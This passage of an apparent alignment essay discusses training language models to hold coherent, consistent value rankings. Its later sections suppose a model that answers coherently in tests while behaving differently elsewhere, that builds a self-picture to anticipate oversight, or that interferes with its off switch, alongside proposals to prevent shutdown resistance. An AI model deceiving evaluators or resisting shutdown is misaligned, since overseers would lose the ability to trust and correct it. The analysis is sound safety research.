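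Training a model to agree with itself could also entrench its ranking of values. A model that usually advises encouragement would probably give that advice more often, whether or not it was right. The risk may be smaller for models already trained to follow instructions than for base models. In the Llama 3.1 family, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-trained versions.

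Consistency training can also improve a model's even-handedness without much change in its own preferences. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports training a model to treat opposing political sides alike. The model scored highest in the comparison on a separate test of even-handedness, while its own policy preferences stayed in the same range as before.

### Replacing the ranking itself

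Mazeika and colleagues tried utility control, which changes what a model prefers, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and recorded what share of the simulated citizens chose each outcome in a pair. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce those shares. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly declined.

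The new preferences matched the model's answers to open questions slightly less often. The model named the option with its highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. Language models played the citizens in the assembly, so the experiment shows that developers can shift a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but not that this target represents the public.

Training a model to match an assembly's preferences doesn't necessarily make it coherent, either. The majority's preferences can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, and a model that copied them would learn the cycle. The developer would have to decide whether to keep it or depart from the vote.

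### What coherence would be good for

Ajayi and colleagues give the most direct argument for training. They argue that people can trust an agent, human or artificial, only if its values are reasonable and its choices under one set of reasons help predict its choices under another. For example, someone who has seen a model recommend telling a friend the truth about a failing project should have some idea of what it would say about a failing marriage. They suggest using scores from their tests as a reward in training.

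Their argument makes a stronger case for predictability than for a single fixed ranking. A model that reliably puts honesty first when the listener has a decision to make, and kindness first otherwise, is easy to predict once people know the rule. People would find it much harder to trust a model whose ranking changed with the order in which the options were listed or from one chat to the next.

Preventing exploitation is another reason to train models to have coherent preferences, at least models that spend money. A seller who controls the order of a list could profit from the order effects that Buchanan and Foster found, without looking for a preference cycle. Training against these effects would protect buyers directly. Cycles are a smaller practical worry because a record of earlier trades can already block a money pump.

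#### Whether trained values carry over

The largest benefit people hope for is that coherent values would guide a model in situations its developers never anticipated. Ajayi and colleagues think coherence is probably necessary for this, but it is not sufficient, because a model can learn to be consistent on one kind of question and stay erratic on others.

Anthropic's attempts to train a model's character have had mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to almost nothing. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that attempts to shape Claude's character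 often affect its behaviour only in narrow settings.

Neither source measured preference cycles, but the warning also applies to coherence training. A developer who penalised circular answers about rice and beans, or even about a thousand invented friends, might get a model that is consistent only on those questions. The sensible check is to exclude whole subjects, and formats such as drafting a message, from training and see whether the model improves on those too.

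### Coherence in the service of bad aims

A model can rank options consistently and still put the wrong one first. Such a model may do more damage than an erratic one, because it would pursue the same bad aim in every conversation. It would also lack the exploitability that Goldstein counts as a safeguard.

Defenders of training models to be coherent can reply that coherence makes bad aims easier to find. Andrews points out that efforts to measure and correct a model's objectives work best when the model behaves consistently enough to have an identifiable objective. That seems right for a model that answers sincerely, but one that had learned to look good in tests could answer coherently there and behave differently elsewhere.

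Pres and colleagues take seriously the related worry that strong pressure for consistency across many situations might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including the fact that developers train and test it. Such a picture could help it anticipate oversight. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately might report deceptive intentions, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the range of checks widens. The first argument assumes that the training worked, which is what is in doubt. The second is stronger, but it depends on developers testing the model in situations where it does not expect scrutiny.

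### Users with different moral views

Fair advice may also require a model to rank values differently for different users. One user may come from a family in which sparing people's feelings matters most, while another may regard any softening of the truth as an insult. If the model gives both the same advice, it may impose one user's outlook on the other.

Pres and colleagues try to accommodate this within consistency training. They argue that users who have declared the same principles should get matching advice, and that users should each get advice that fits their own principles where those principles conflict. They add that users should supply or agree to their profile, so that the model does not infer it from characteristics such as race or sex.

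This answers the objection to a single universal ranking, but it makes the target harder to define, because a model can change its advice in the same way whether a user states a moral outlook or demands agreement. Asking for the outlook before the model gives a view helps, since a principle that the user raises only after an unwelcome answer is more likely to be pressure. The developer must also decide when a user's outlook should no longer affect the advice. For example, a user's belief in kindness is a poor reason to let a friend invest his savings without knowing the relevant facts.

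### Gaps in preferences and willingness to shut down

Training a model to rank every pair of outcomes could remove gaps in its preferences that some researchers want to keep. Thornley has proposed using such gaps to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown. The system would have no preference between an outcome with an early shutdown and one with a late shutdown. It would still rank outcomes with the same shutdown time, so it could do useful work.

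Indifference would not have the same effect, because the system would have a reason to interfere with the off switch if it expected slightly better results from running longer. A gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, can remain despite such a small improvement. The system would then have no preference for giving up even a little to delay or hasten its shutdown.

A supporter of complete rankings can answer that this gap in the model's preferences concerns only the timing of shutdown, and that the model could still rank honesty, kindness and everything else. The two aims are compatible in principle, but a model with no preference between two options may choose differently on different occasions, and training that penalizes inconsistent answers would penalize this too. A developer who wanted both would have to exempt comparisons about shutdown timing from the penalty,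 then check that the gap had survived the rest of the training.

### Changing one's mind for a good reason

A model that never changed its position would resist flattery but also ignore good arguments. Developers' stated aims reflect both concerns. OpenAI instructed its models, in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, not to change their stance merely to agree with a user. Anthropic asked Claude, in the constitution it published for the model in January 2026, to keep its values under persistent pressure, and also to approach moral questions without dogmatism and with some uncertainty between competing views.

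Consistency training can require a model to change its answer. Pres and colleagues also describe equivariance, in which a particular change to the question should produce a matching change in the answer. A developer could pair the original question about the friend with one version in which the user merely objects and another in which the friend is about to invest his savings. The model would lose points for changing its advice in the first case and for failing to reconsider it in the second.

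Someone has to decide which changes in a conversation count as good reasons for a model to change its judgment. Andrews's penalties don't need human labels because logic or arithmetic determines what counts as a contradiction. But training a model to tell a good argument about honesty from a merely persistent one requires moral judgments, which people must supply or trust another model to supply. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of consistency training on flexibility is an open question, and they do not want models to be perfectly consistent.

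### Doubts about preferences as a standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) rejects the framework behind most of these proposals. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that some values may be impossible to compare, and that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. It proposes judging an AI system by standards suited to its social role, such as those for a good assistant. On this view, a model's advice about the friend should be honest, considerate and well informed, and it may not matter whether a utility function could describe that advice.

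The best reply is that role-based standards also require some consistency. A good doctor or lawyer treats similar cases alike and can explain why two cases differ. Testing for order effects and unexplained reversals would therefore be useful even to someone who thinks utility functions are the wrong model. The reply does not support requiring completeness, because good advisers sometimes say that two options are too different to rank and leave the choice to the person who has to live with it.
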